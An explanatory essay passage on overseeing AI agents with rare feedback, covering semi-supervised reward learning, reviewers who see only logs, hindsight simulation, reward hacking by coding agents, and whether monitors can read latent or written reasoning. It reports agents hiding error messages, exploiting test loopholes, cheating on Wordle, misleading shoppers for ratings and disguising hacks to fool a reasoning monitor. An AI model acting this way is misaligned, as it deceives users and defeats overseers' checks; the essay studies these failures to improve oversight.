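Amodei and colleagues propose semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or runs, but its performance on every run counts. Training only on the graded runs would usually be very slow. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and reliably as if someone had graded everything.

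Ungraded runs still show what happens after each action, so the agent can use them to improve its predictions of an action's effects. A developer can also train a reward model on the graded runs, use it to predict grades for the ungraded ones, and give less weight to uncertain predictions.

Much of the problem is finding proxies, which are easily obtained signals that predict the careful grade, and learning when they stop being valid. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot could learn that the answer to "Is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and later that a check for visible dirt is an even easier proxy to obtain. For the survey agent, the careful grade might come from a statistician who reads the whole trajectory, and the proxy might be the user's satisfaction in the morning.

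Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, where the agent sees the reward on a random 10% of runs. They suggested moving next to Atari games, where the agent sees only a few real rewards and has to learn to read the score on the screen. In a harder version, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one, which would test whether it had learned that the display is only a proxy.

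Other researchers have since turned the proposal into specific learning problems. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent receives rewards in a few settings and must learn to succeed in many others by practising without them. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) uses recorded runs, including some demonstrations whose individual steps people have labelled. The method assigns a reward of zero to all unlabelled steps, and the reward model learns from both kinds of step. Zero is a sensible guess when most steps achieve nothing, but it is too low for good steps that nobody labelled.

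### Asking for the most useful grades

The agent may also be able to choose which rewards it sees. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent decides at each step what to do and whether to look at the resulting reward, which costs a fixed amount *c*. It tries to maximise

total reward − *c* × number of rewards observed

so a grade is worth requesting only if it is likely to improve later decisions by more than *c*.

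*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives two examples of where an agent should ask for feedback. In the first, the agent has no choice of action until it reaches a fork after several steps. It should ask only at the fork, because the earlier rewards can't affect any choice. In the second, the fork comes first and every later reward helps determine which branch is better, so the agent should ask everywhere. The choice between deleting people and estimating their incomes is like the early fork in the second example. A grade at call 180 is useful, but so are grades for the findings that depend on that choice.

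Learned high-level actions can prevent the agent from asking about such forks. If the agent decides what to ask at the level of its 40 high-level actions, it can ask whether "clean the data" went well, but not about the choice at call 180.

### When rare reviews encourage openness

Amodei and colleagues suggest that a rare but reliable grade may encourage an agent to be open, because the agent benefits when easily obtained feedback accurately predicts that grade. For example, if a robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer predicts what a thorough inspection would find, so the robot has a reason not to hide it. The researchers had not tested this idea.

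Whether it happens depends on how training uses the rare grades. Suppose the user scores 19 of every 20 runs and a statistician scores the other one. The scores below are invented.

| Choice at call 180 | User's score | Statistician's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the people | 1.0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Estimate their incomes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.525 |

If training averages the scores, the agent learns to delete. It would learn to estimate instead only if each of the statistician's scores counted more than 9.5 times as much as each of the user's. A semi-supervised learner uses the same reviews to correct the proxy. It learns that the user's satisfaction is misleading after a deletion, and lowers the scores for deletions in the other 19 runs too. This works only if the reward model receives some information that distinguishes deleting from estimating, such as the number of people left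 in the file.

The argument for openness fails if the rare grade is unreliable. A statistician who reads only the finished report can be misled in the same way as the user, and the agent then gains by misleading both. The argument also fails if the agent can tell which runs the statistician will review. It can then behave well on those runs and delete people from the data on the others, so the statistician's grades never provide the evidence needed to correct the proxy.

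### How long a rare fault survives

Even a perfect reviewer needs time to come across a rare fault. Suppose the agent deletes people in 1% of its runs, and a person picks one run in 20 at random, reads it in full and always recognises the deletion. The chance that any given run is both faulty and reviewed is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The chance of at least one catch in *n* runs is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

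which reaches 95% at about 5,990 runs. By then some 60 runs have been faulty, and the person has read about 300. Even an evens chance of a catch takes 1,386 runs, about 14 of them faulty.

At one run a night, 5,990 runs take more than 16 years. A company with 6,000 runs a day would complete that many in a day, but its staff would have to read 300 trajectories. If they found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that the fault rate was below about 1%. To show that it was below 0.1%, they would have to review nearly 3,000 trajectories without finding a fault. If reviewers recognise the fault only half the time, the number of runs needed rises from 5,990 to almost 12,000.

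The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently at a steady rate, which is doubtful for an agent that remembers earlier work. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and could access the hidden solution. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three often took several games to discover the cheat, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. A reviewer who saw only the early games might have approved an agent that cheated in most of the later ones.

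### A reviewer who sees only the log

If the person sees only part of each run, reviewing more runs may not help. Lang and colleagues show this with their software-installation example, in which the agent can keep error messages out of the log. The agent has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. In this version, hiding the error message after a failure subtracts another 1.

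| What happens after the driver is installed | True value | Score from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs successfully | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error is visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops without trying CUDA | 1 | −2 |

The last two cases produce identical logs. The person thinks they are equally likely and so scores both at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

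If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the person scores it correctly. An agent that hides errors is worth only 3.0, but the person gives it an average score of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. More judgements of the same logs would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate of 4.5 more precise.

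Greater suspicion helps in this case, but only if the person thinks the chance that a silent log hides a failure is above five in six. Suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver, because an attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But a person who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure scores stopping at −4.4. Training then teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway, with the errors visible, to avoid suspicion.

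In the first case, even a learning method given the person's exact beliefs learned to hide errors, because successful installations produce the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages. When the feedback does contain enough information to determine the values, Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in what the method learns.

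A different kind of feedback would help more. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of combining judgements of partial views, which are easy to collect, with a few judgements of the full run, which take more effort, much as in semi-supervised learning. By inspecting the system behind a silent log, a person can find out whether the agent hid a failure there, which no number of further logs could reveal. A few such checks would also show how often a silent log means a hidden failure. If the person always knew that rate exactly and reasoned perfectly from it, the average scores would be correct. But training changes how often the agent hides errors, so the person would have to keep checking.

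### Waiting to see the consequences

People can also misjudge a run because its consequences haven't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which courses to take. A shopping chatbot that falsely says a television has 8K resolution may get a high rating at the end of the conversation, because the customer expects to enjoy the television.

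Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. After the customer decides, a model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K, and the customer then rates the advice. A simulation with mistakes can still remove the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulating model isn't given the conversation, because the chatbot then can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims.

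Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people in ten scenarios. Each person had a requirement to meet, talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

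| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, but the ratings differed by more than a point afterwards. On average, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing.

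These outcomes were easy to simulate because a product either meets a stated requirement or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations. In the survey example, the simulator would need some information about the 3,000 missing people. If it started from the finished report, it might simulate a country in which most households are coping, and the user would be as pleased in hindsight as before. MONA removes the incentive to plan for later results, and rewarding an agent for a simulated future brings it back, so this approach may suit a single piece of advice better than a night of connected decisions.

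### Training on final results

Most recent experiments with language-model agents use a program to judge the agent's work, typically a set of tests that runs when the agent finishes. These experiments show what agents can learn from outcome feedback when every run receives it, even if it is sparse within the run.

Rare feedback can teach an agent a great deal. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks that take dozens of turns in simulated apps. The agent received a reward only at the end of each task, and only if it passed every test. Its success rate rose by more than 50 percentage points, to 86.9% on the standard test set, and it topped the public leaderboard in February 2026.

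The method depends on repeating each task many times. It learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a group in which all the attempts succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* contains both outcomes is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent succeeds at a hard task 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success and one failure is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers thought training on hard tasks was harmful because their groups of attempts were too small. A program can easily grade 32 attempts, but a person would have to judge 32 nights of work on the same survey. With only two nights to compare, the chance is 9.5%.

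The formula also shows why a rare fault is hard to remove by training. If 1% of runs contain the deletion and the judge always recognises it, only about 27% of groups of 32 runs include one to mark down.

Agents also learn to exploit the tests. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on programming tasks whose tests had loopholes, such as files that exposed the expected answers. Reward hacking changed little for 50 training steps, then rose sharply around step 72. In the last ten of the 160 steps, 66% of attempts passed the visible tests without solving the task. The trained agent solved slightly fewer new tasks than the original model. The model had seen 3,000 examples of hacking before this training began, so the experiment shows how quickly rewards can spread such behavior, but not how often agents would discover it themselves.

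Lu and colleagues compared several remedies, all of which used automatic checks instead of human reviewers. A new task counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in eight attempts.

| Response to suspected hacking | Hacking over the whole of training | Solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise what a monitor flags in the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Remove the affected tasks | 44.6% | 21.7% |
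| Penalise what checks on the running code flag | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave the reward unchanged and repair the tests | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught less than 1% of hacks after step 67, because the agent learned to give its shortcuts innocent explanations. Removing the affected tasks left only five of the original 256. Penalties worked when they were based on what the code did, but they sometimes punished correct solutions. Repairing a test avoids this and affects every later attempt at the task, whereas a low grade applies to a single attempt.

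Larger projects report similar problems. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found that runs in which its coding agent looked up an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so a reward based on the final tests favors looking up solutions. Better tasks and a monitor that examined the whole trajectory reduced the share of tasks that agents passed by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%. *T1* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for each test it passed could encourage it to prolong its runs, and that the number of turns grew uncontrollably in some experiments.

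Scoring each step doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent was trained on a model's scores for each turn as well as on the final result. After 30 updates, the turn scores kept rising while the final results got worse. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing the edit. Gradually reducing the weight of the turn scores fixed this and gave slightly better results than outcome feedback alone. Chen and colleagues add that if developers train and evaluate agents with step scores based on the same idea of progress, both sets of scores may miss the same failures.

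Several tests of finished agents suggest that longer tasks give them more opportunities for hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some of the gap came from agents trying and failing to make the parts work together. But one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests.

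Agents are tempted to cheat partly because it takes less effort. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), attempts to cheat on very long software tasks used between 5% and 45% as much text as honest work on the same tasks. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks examined but never earned a reward for it, which suggests that carefully built tests can prevent successful cheating. Cheating rates also vary widely between models, from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026).

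### What each label costs

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people exaggerate how often an AI system's actions will be beyond human understanding. Given enough time, a person could usually work out whether an action was good, but the agent takes too many actions for anyone to spend that long on each. Oversight methods therefore help mainly by reducing the human time needed for a judgement of a given quality. Some actions may be so subtle that judging one would use up a project's entire budget, and for those it makes no difference whether the obstacle is the cost of judging them or the limits of human understanding.

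On this view, an overseer has to decide how much time to give each label (a grade or comparison). Suppose reviewers have 200 hours. They can read 50 trajectories for four hours each, or 2,400 finished reports for five minutes each. If the careful readers always recognise a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, they have about a 40% chance of finding it at least once. If the quick readers recognise it one time in 20, their chance is about 70%, though they may also raise many false alarms. The quick method is better at finding the fault as long as it catches more than one case in 48. But if the reports contain no trace of the deletion, quick readers can't recognise it, and all 2,400 labels are useless for finding it.

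The essay suggests that if more powerful models learn more from each example, developers may do best with far fewer and more expensive labels than they use today. It also distinguishes producing too few labels from producing them too late. Hiring more reviewers can produce more labels, but reviewers hired in March still have to wait if the evidence they need is a census in June.

A few human judgements can have a large effect when they tell the agent what to do. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build tests that would be difficult for AI systems, so lower scores meant better work. The main model scored 90 on the test the agent built alone, 84.4 when the agent was given a one-sentence description of what to test, and 43.5 when it was given detailed instructions and a selection of source material. In another trial, the agent had stopped making progress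 after five rounds. Three specific instructions from a person brought the score down to 64.2, compared with 88.1 for a copy of the agent that continued without help.

These were single runs with ten test tasks each, and the detailed instructions came with better material, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere. But the results support asking the user for guidance before the run, since a page of instructions can give the agent information that would otherwise take a very large number of verdicts to learn.

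## Whether people can read learned high-level actions

An overseer who grades or instructs an agent at the level of its high-level actions needs to know what those actions do. This is hardest to find out when an action exists only as a pattern of activations, because nothing in training favors patterns that people would recognise. Researchers have found these activation patterns and worked out what some of them do, but mostly in small agents whose correct subgoals they already knew.

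### Options that collapse

For years, agents using deep networks often learned options too trivial to be worth reading. Kobayashi and colleagues, citing a 2021 survey of the field, say that Option-Critic and similar methods tend to fail in practice and often converge to degenerate options.

An option can degenerate by stopping after a single step, which makes it equivalent to a primitive action. It can also run for the whole task, so that the high-level policy makes only one choice. The reward doesn't prevent either outcome, because an agent can carry out the best policy with a chain of one-step options or a single long one, and so earn as much as an agent with sensible subtasks.

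In the survey example, one-step options would give the user a list of 2,000 entries, and an all-night option would give just one, "do the analysis". A penalty for switching between options discourages the long list but makes the single entry more likely. Developers therefore have to tune the penalty until the options look about right, which requires some idea of what the right options are.

### Finding subgoals inside a sequence model

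In December 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues at Google instead looked for high-level actions inside a network that had already learned to imitate other agents.

The experiments used two simulated worlds. In the grid world, an agent moves around a seven-by-seven board with four walls and eight colored cells, and must step on certain colors in a set order. In the other, a four-legged robot called the ant must visit colored areas in order. It moves by setting the force at each of its eight joints. Stepping on the wrong color ends the attempt. A subgoal is a pair of colors in the grid world and a single color for the ant.

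Expert agents of varying skill produced recordings of easy tasks, each with three subgoals. The recordings included the experts' observations and actions, but not their rewards or goals. The network learned to predict an expert's next action from everything earlier in the recording, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

Predicting well requires some information about where the expert is heading. The researchers looked for it with probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a fact about the situation from a network's activations. In the grid world, the probes identified the current subgoal with growing confidence as the expert moved, and they worked better on the middle and later layers than on the early ones.

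A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. So the researchers also changed the activations. At one layer, they replaced the activation vector *e* with

*e* + *Ue*

where *U* is a matrix that they call a controller. They trained one controller for each subgoal and left the network's own weights alone. With the controller for blue switched on, the ant walks to the blue area. By switching on the controllers in the right order, the researchers solved new tasks that were longer than any in the recordings, with a high success rate. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, probably because the later layers turn a subgoal into individual movements.

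The probes and these controllers both relied on the true subgoal labels. The researchers then added a second network, the metacontroller, which learned to produce controllers without them. It takes in the first network's activations, and at each step *t* it proposes a new controller code *z̃*ₜ and a switching value βₜ between 0 and 1. The code in force is then

*z*ₜ = βₜ*z̃*ₜ + (1 − βₜ)*z*ₜ₋₁

When β is 0, the old controller stays on, and when β is 1, the new one replaces it. During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording as input, including where the expert eventually goes. It is trained to improve predictions of the expert's next action, with a penalty on the amount of information in its codes. The penalty discourages passing on details of the future at every step.

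The metacontroller received no information about when subgoals changed, and its objective contained no explicit penalty for switching. After training, β stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to almost 1 when the expert switched to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the division into subgoals as essentially perfect, even for the ant. Each code also kept its meaning, such as "go to blue", in new layouts.

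This worked only because the first network's weights stayed fixed. When the researchers trained both networks together on the same objective, most settings produced only one switch, at the very start of the recording, so a single option again lasted the whole recording. The training figures didn't show this problem because the two networks were still minimising the objective.

### Reinforcement learning on the controllers

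The final tasks were harder than those in the recordings. The agent had to reach six subgoals in a row in the grid world, or four as the ant, and its only reward was a 1 at the end. The recordings contained none of the transitions between subgoals that these tasks required.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from, because the imitating network completed the task about once in a million attempts. Kobayashi and colleagues' new method, internal RL, replaces the part of the metacontroller that sees the future with a policy that sees only the past, and keeps the rest of both networks fixed. This policy chooses a controller code, which stays in use until the switching unit signals a change. An ant's run can contain up to 500 sets of joint movements, but if the switching works, the policy makes only about four choices.

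| Method | Result within a million attempts |
|---|---|
| Internal RL | High success rate in both worlds |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions | Did not learn |
| CompILE, an earlier way to learn high-level actions from recordings | Did not learn |
| Internal RL with a new controller at every step | Succeeded fairly often at first, but did not improve |
| Internal RL after training both networks together | Success stayed close to zero |

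The version that chooses a new controller at every step shows how much long actions help by themselves. Its controllers could sometimes complete the task, but it had the same difficulty as a survey agent that learns from 2,000 choices instead of 40.

The experiment shows that learned high-level actions can be useful and still match human categories closely, but its conditions were favorable. The experts pursued separate subgoals that the researchers had designed. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their set-up was highly controlled and leave larger models to later work. They hope metacontrollers will help people interpret language models. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for that purpose, break down the activations at a single moment, whereas a controller corresponds to something the model does over a period of time.

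### Who supplies the labels

Kobayashi and colleagues had a list of true subgoals, which they used to train the probes and to check what the metacontroller had found. The overseer of a real agent has no such list. If someone attached a metacontroller to the survey agent, it might show that controller 17 ran from call 151 to call 200. It would be useful for the user to learn where one action ended and the next began, but they still wouldn't know that controller 17 cleans data, or that it deletes the data of people who skipped a question.

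Analysts could write the labels themselves. They might read several hundred groups of calls, mark each as "cleaning", "weighting" and so on, and train a probe to recognise each kind in later runs. The probe could detect only the categories they chose. If they used "cleaning" both for deleting people from the data and for estimating people's incomes, the probe would label both that way too. If they labelled deletion separately but it occurred in only 1% of cleaning stages, 500 labelled cleaning stages would include about five examples to learn from.

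An overseer can also test controllers without labels in advance. They could switch on controller 17 for a file with many missing incomes, then for a file with few, and see what the agent does to each. In a small grid world, the overseer could try nearly every situation, but with office work they have to think of the file that reveals the fault.

A probe that works well can still give a wrong idea of what controls an agent. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent built on gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, which had to collect a key and open a door in a grid world. Before the model wrote any reasoning, probes could detect from its activations with 100% accuracy whether it had the key. But editing activations that the probes could decode easily changed the agent's actions much less than swapping in reasoning text from another decision.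 In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

So a probe that detects refusals in the survey agent's activations would not show that refusals determine whom the agent deletes. Controllers provide better evidence because switching one on changes what the agent does.

### Building the choices into a language model

Other researchers have given language models an explicit variable for each choice, which a person can inspect or set. *OLLM* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, April 2026) modifies a 1.7-billion-parameter model to offer ten numbered options for every token (a word or part of a word). During training, an added component receives the correct next token and assigns it to one of the ten options. Afterwards, a small policy chooses the option without access to the correct token.

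On difficult math problems, ordinary fine-tuned versions of the model got 51% of final answers right. The modified version got about 70% right with the best possible option at every token, a theoretical ceiling that the policy did not reach by itself.

Sharma and colleagues say that the options make the reasoning easier to interpret because different options can lead it in different logical directions, but their evidence is a handful of sample outputs. Each option lasts for one token, so it is closer to a single tool call than to a high-level action like "clean the data". An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore has 1,000 option numbers. These numbers don't have fixed meanings, because the method deliberately allows the same word to belong to option 3 in one context and option 7 in another.

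They also measured the original model's uncertainty about the next token. The model was highly uncertain at 58% of positions and almost certain at about 15%. In the examples they inspected, the uncertainty was mostly at the beginnings of phrases and expressions. They suggest that the model settles on a line of reasoning at these points and then continues it.

*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, July 2026) used a similar observation to look for choices that cover a whole solution. A router picks a code *z* for a problem, and a generator uses both to write the solution. Ideally, each group of similar codes corresponds to one strategy, such as a particular sorting algorithm.

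The difficulty is that a trained language model can already produce solutions of every kind without a code. When Altabaa and Lafferty used standard training, the model ignored *z* and its solutions remained as varied as before, so the code described nothing. They fixed this by giving more weight to tokens that the original model found hard to predict, since those are often the points at which one strategy departs from another. In its simplest form, the weight is proportional to

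−log *p*

where *p* is the probability that the original model gave to the token. A token with a probability of 0.5 then counts about 69 times as much as one with a probability of 0.99. (The full method mixes this with equal weights for all tokens.)

They tested the new method on six kinds of synthetic problem, including sorting, adding long numbers and finding a path through a grid. To check whether a code had a stable meaning, they reused the code from one problem on a related one and measured how often the two solutions followed the same strategy. Strategies carried over with codes from the new method but not with codes from standard training.

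However, when one model learned all six kinds of problem, the same code could stand for one strategy in sorting and an unrelated one in addition. A reader would need a separate list of what the codes mean for each kind of task. The researchers withheld the names of the strategies during training but needed them to score the results. They leave open whether the method works on reasoning that has no agreed list of strategies.

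The test could still help an overseer. If the survey agent used such codes, the overseer could take the code from the March cleaning stage, apply it to the June file, and compare how the agent treated missing incomes in the two files. A difference could mean that retraining had changed what the code does.

### Written and latent reasoning

Latent reasoning takes fewer tokens than a written chain of thought, so it costs less to run. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) measured how much harder a model is to monitor when it reasons this way.

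The researchers compared four versions of a small, one-billion-parameter language model on math problems and everyday questions. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning first, and two used latent reasoning methods called CODI and SIM-CoT. CODI learns latent states that prepare the model for its answer as written reasoning would. SIM-CoT also trains each latent state to represent one written step.

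The monitors had to detect whether a model relied on a hint. Each question came in two forms, one with a remark from the user giving the correct answer, for example that it was probably 1020, and one without. The model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the remark and a different answer without it. Some versions of the model ignored hints, so the researchers first trained all of them to use hints.

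Each monitor received only the run with the hint. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case of reliance above a randomly chosen case without reliance, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are from sets of questions not used to train the monitors.

| How the model reasons | Math, from text | Math, from activations | Social questions, from text | Social questions, from activations |
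|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent, CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

For latent reasoning, the text comes from the logit lens, which finds the words closest to each latent state. For the model without reasoning, the text is only the answer. Activations gave better results than text in seven of the eight comparisons, and the subject of the questions generally mattered more than the form of the reasoning.

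On math questions, the written reasoning helped reveal when the model relied on a hint, because it often contradicted the answer. The model's answer disagreed with its last calculation 79% of the time when it relied on a hint, compared with 4% otherwise. Everyday questions allow more than one plausible argument, and the chosen answer was missing from the reasoning in 26% of cases where the model relied on a hint and 7% of the others. When the researchers created a mismatch by pairing the answers that relied on hints with reasoning from random other questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

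The survey agent's work is closer to the everyday questions. The agent can give sensible reasons for dropping incomplete records, so a reader may find no contradiction in its written reasoning.

SIM-CoT includes a decoder that turns latent states back into written steps, but the decoder's text didn't improve detection. On everyday questions, the decoder produced little more than an uninformative phrase beginning with "People". Training latent states to correspond to readable steps doesn't guarantee that someone can later recover those steps.

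These monitors learned from labelled examples, but the researchers could create the labels by running each question with and without the hint. An overseer could similarly give the survey agent two copies of a file, for example, with one altered so that the people who skipped the income question appear wealthy, and record whether the agent treats the copies differently. This is much easier than obtaining true subgoal labels, though it covers only influences that someone has thought to test.

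Ferreira and colleagues studied only one small model, which they had trained to rely on hints, and they tested only correct hints. Earlier work found that removing the latent states doesn't make such models worse at everyday questions, so those states may have contained little to find. Larger models that depend on latent reasoning could be easier or harder to read.

An agent can also make a decision before writing the text that appears to explain it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their agent throughout its reasoning and forced it to choose an action. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the agent stated a choice in the text, it nearly always did so after that point, a median of 523 tokens later.

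### How much a model can work out without writing

If models could do only simple work in their activations, an overseer could expect to find any complicated plan in the text they write. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) tested whether models are limited in this way, using a puzzle that resembles a road map. Several roads lead out from a central town, and each passes through the same number of other towns. The model receives a list of which towns are neighbors and the name of the last town on one road. It has to name the first town on that road without writing anything else. All the roads look alike, so the model has to trace the whole road to find the answer.

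Each trained model practised on roads of one length and learned only from the correct final answer.

| Model | Longest road it could handle, in steps |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after training on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with worked examples and its reasoning turned off | 7 |
| Best trained models, on longer roads than they had practised | 8 |
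| Model trained to write out each step | 20, the longest attempted |

A model passed at a given length if it reliably beat guessing, even by a small margin. Models trained directly on roads of six, seven or eight steps learned nothing, although models trained on shorter roads could handle some of these lengths. The main obstacle was therefore discovering the method from final answers alone. Training on final answers is a very small-scale case of outcome feedback, and the result suggests that an agent with rare feedback would seldom discover a long plan entirely inside its activations.

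Xu and colleagues concluded that models may have to write out complex plans, which would support relying on the chain of thought. They thought this limit was unlikely to disappear abruptly in the strongest models of the time.

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results for math. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes.

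These measurements don't directly contradict the puzzle results. The 40 minutes reflect how hard a problem is for a student, not how many steps a model must take in sequence. A student may spend most of that time searching for a useful theorem that a model recalls immediately, or trying approaches one at a time when a model can evaluate several at once. The puzzle is designed to prevent such shortcuts, so a model might solve a 40-minute problem and still fail to trace a nine-step road.

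The institute's result weakens the broader conclusion that difficult work forces a model to write out its reasoning. The newest model in the puzzle study was GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra may have a different design. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. Each pass could add steps of reasoning before the next token. Giving GPT-6 Astra the road puzzle would show whether it can do more steps without writing than the older models could, or whether the math problems simply need fewer steps.

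A model can also learn a method by writing out its steps and later use it without writing them. Xu and colleagues taught a small network to write out the steps, then gradually removed them from its training. The network could then handle six steps without writing when choosing between two routes, twice as many as the same kind of network learned to handle on its own. A language-model agent might similarly learn a method for cleaning data in readable steps and later carry it out without writing any text.

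Some of the growth in unwritten reasoning seems to come from ordinary progress, so developers can strengthen it without intending to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text are better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and reducing it is a basic aim of that training. Some changes in architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. draganover wants every leading company to publish the relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning for its own models.

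The same study measured how well models can control their reasoning text when asked, because text a model can control is weaker evidence of how it reached a decision. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. Earlier OpenAI work found that control increased with model size but fell quickly with training after the initial stage, so the effect of this later training probably depends on what it contains. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

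For now, written reasoning still helps monitors where it exists. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors did better in practical settings when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

### Human and non-human concepts

Each success in reading a learned action involved a category people already had, such as a color in a grid, a known sorting algorithm or reliance on a hint. These successes don't settle the disagreement over non-human concepts among the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed.

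The metacontroller is evidence that learned concepts will mostly stay familiar. It found the researchers' subgoals without labels because the first network had already learned them by imitating agents that pursued them. Language models may similarly learn human subgoals from their training text. An unfamiliar concept may also be easy enough to explain. For example, a reader can understand "records that cause trouble in later steps" and object to deleting every record it covers.

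Some of the evidence that people can't read learned high-level actions comes from the same experiment. When both networks trained together, the division into human subgoals disappeared even though the networks still met the training objective. The Google researchers had frozen their first network, but companies usually keep training the whole language model on task rewards. A concept that is hard to put into words would also matter a great deal to an overseer who depends on readable labels.

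Current tests can't settle the disagreement, because they score how well a learned action matches a human category. A low score could mean that the action matches no human category or that the probe was badly trained. A more informative test would measure how much of an agent's behavior the known categories fail to predict. Suppose the categories correctly predict what the survey agent does with 95% of the records. If the agent drops the other 500 records, and all of them come from struggling households, the share of households that are coping rises from 48% to 50.5%, and the user again reads that most households are coping.

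## Whether reviewers find the decisions that matter in a long run

Even if the survey agent's reasoning is latent, the deletion at call 180 is a tool call in the saved record. People who build monitors therefore treat oversight largely as a search problem. Someone who reads whole runs at random may have to read thousands to catch a rare fault, whereas a program can read every run in full, pick out the few decisions that could change the result, and show them to the user with the evidence. If it picks ten calls, the user can review them in ten minutes, at a minute each.

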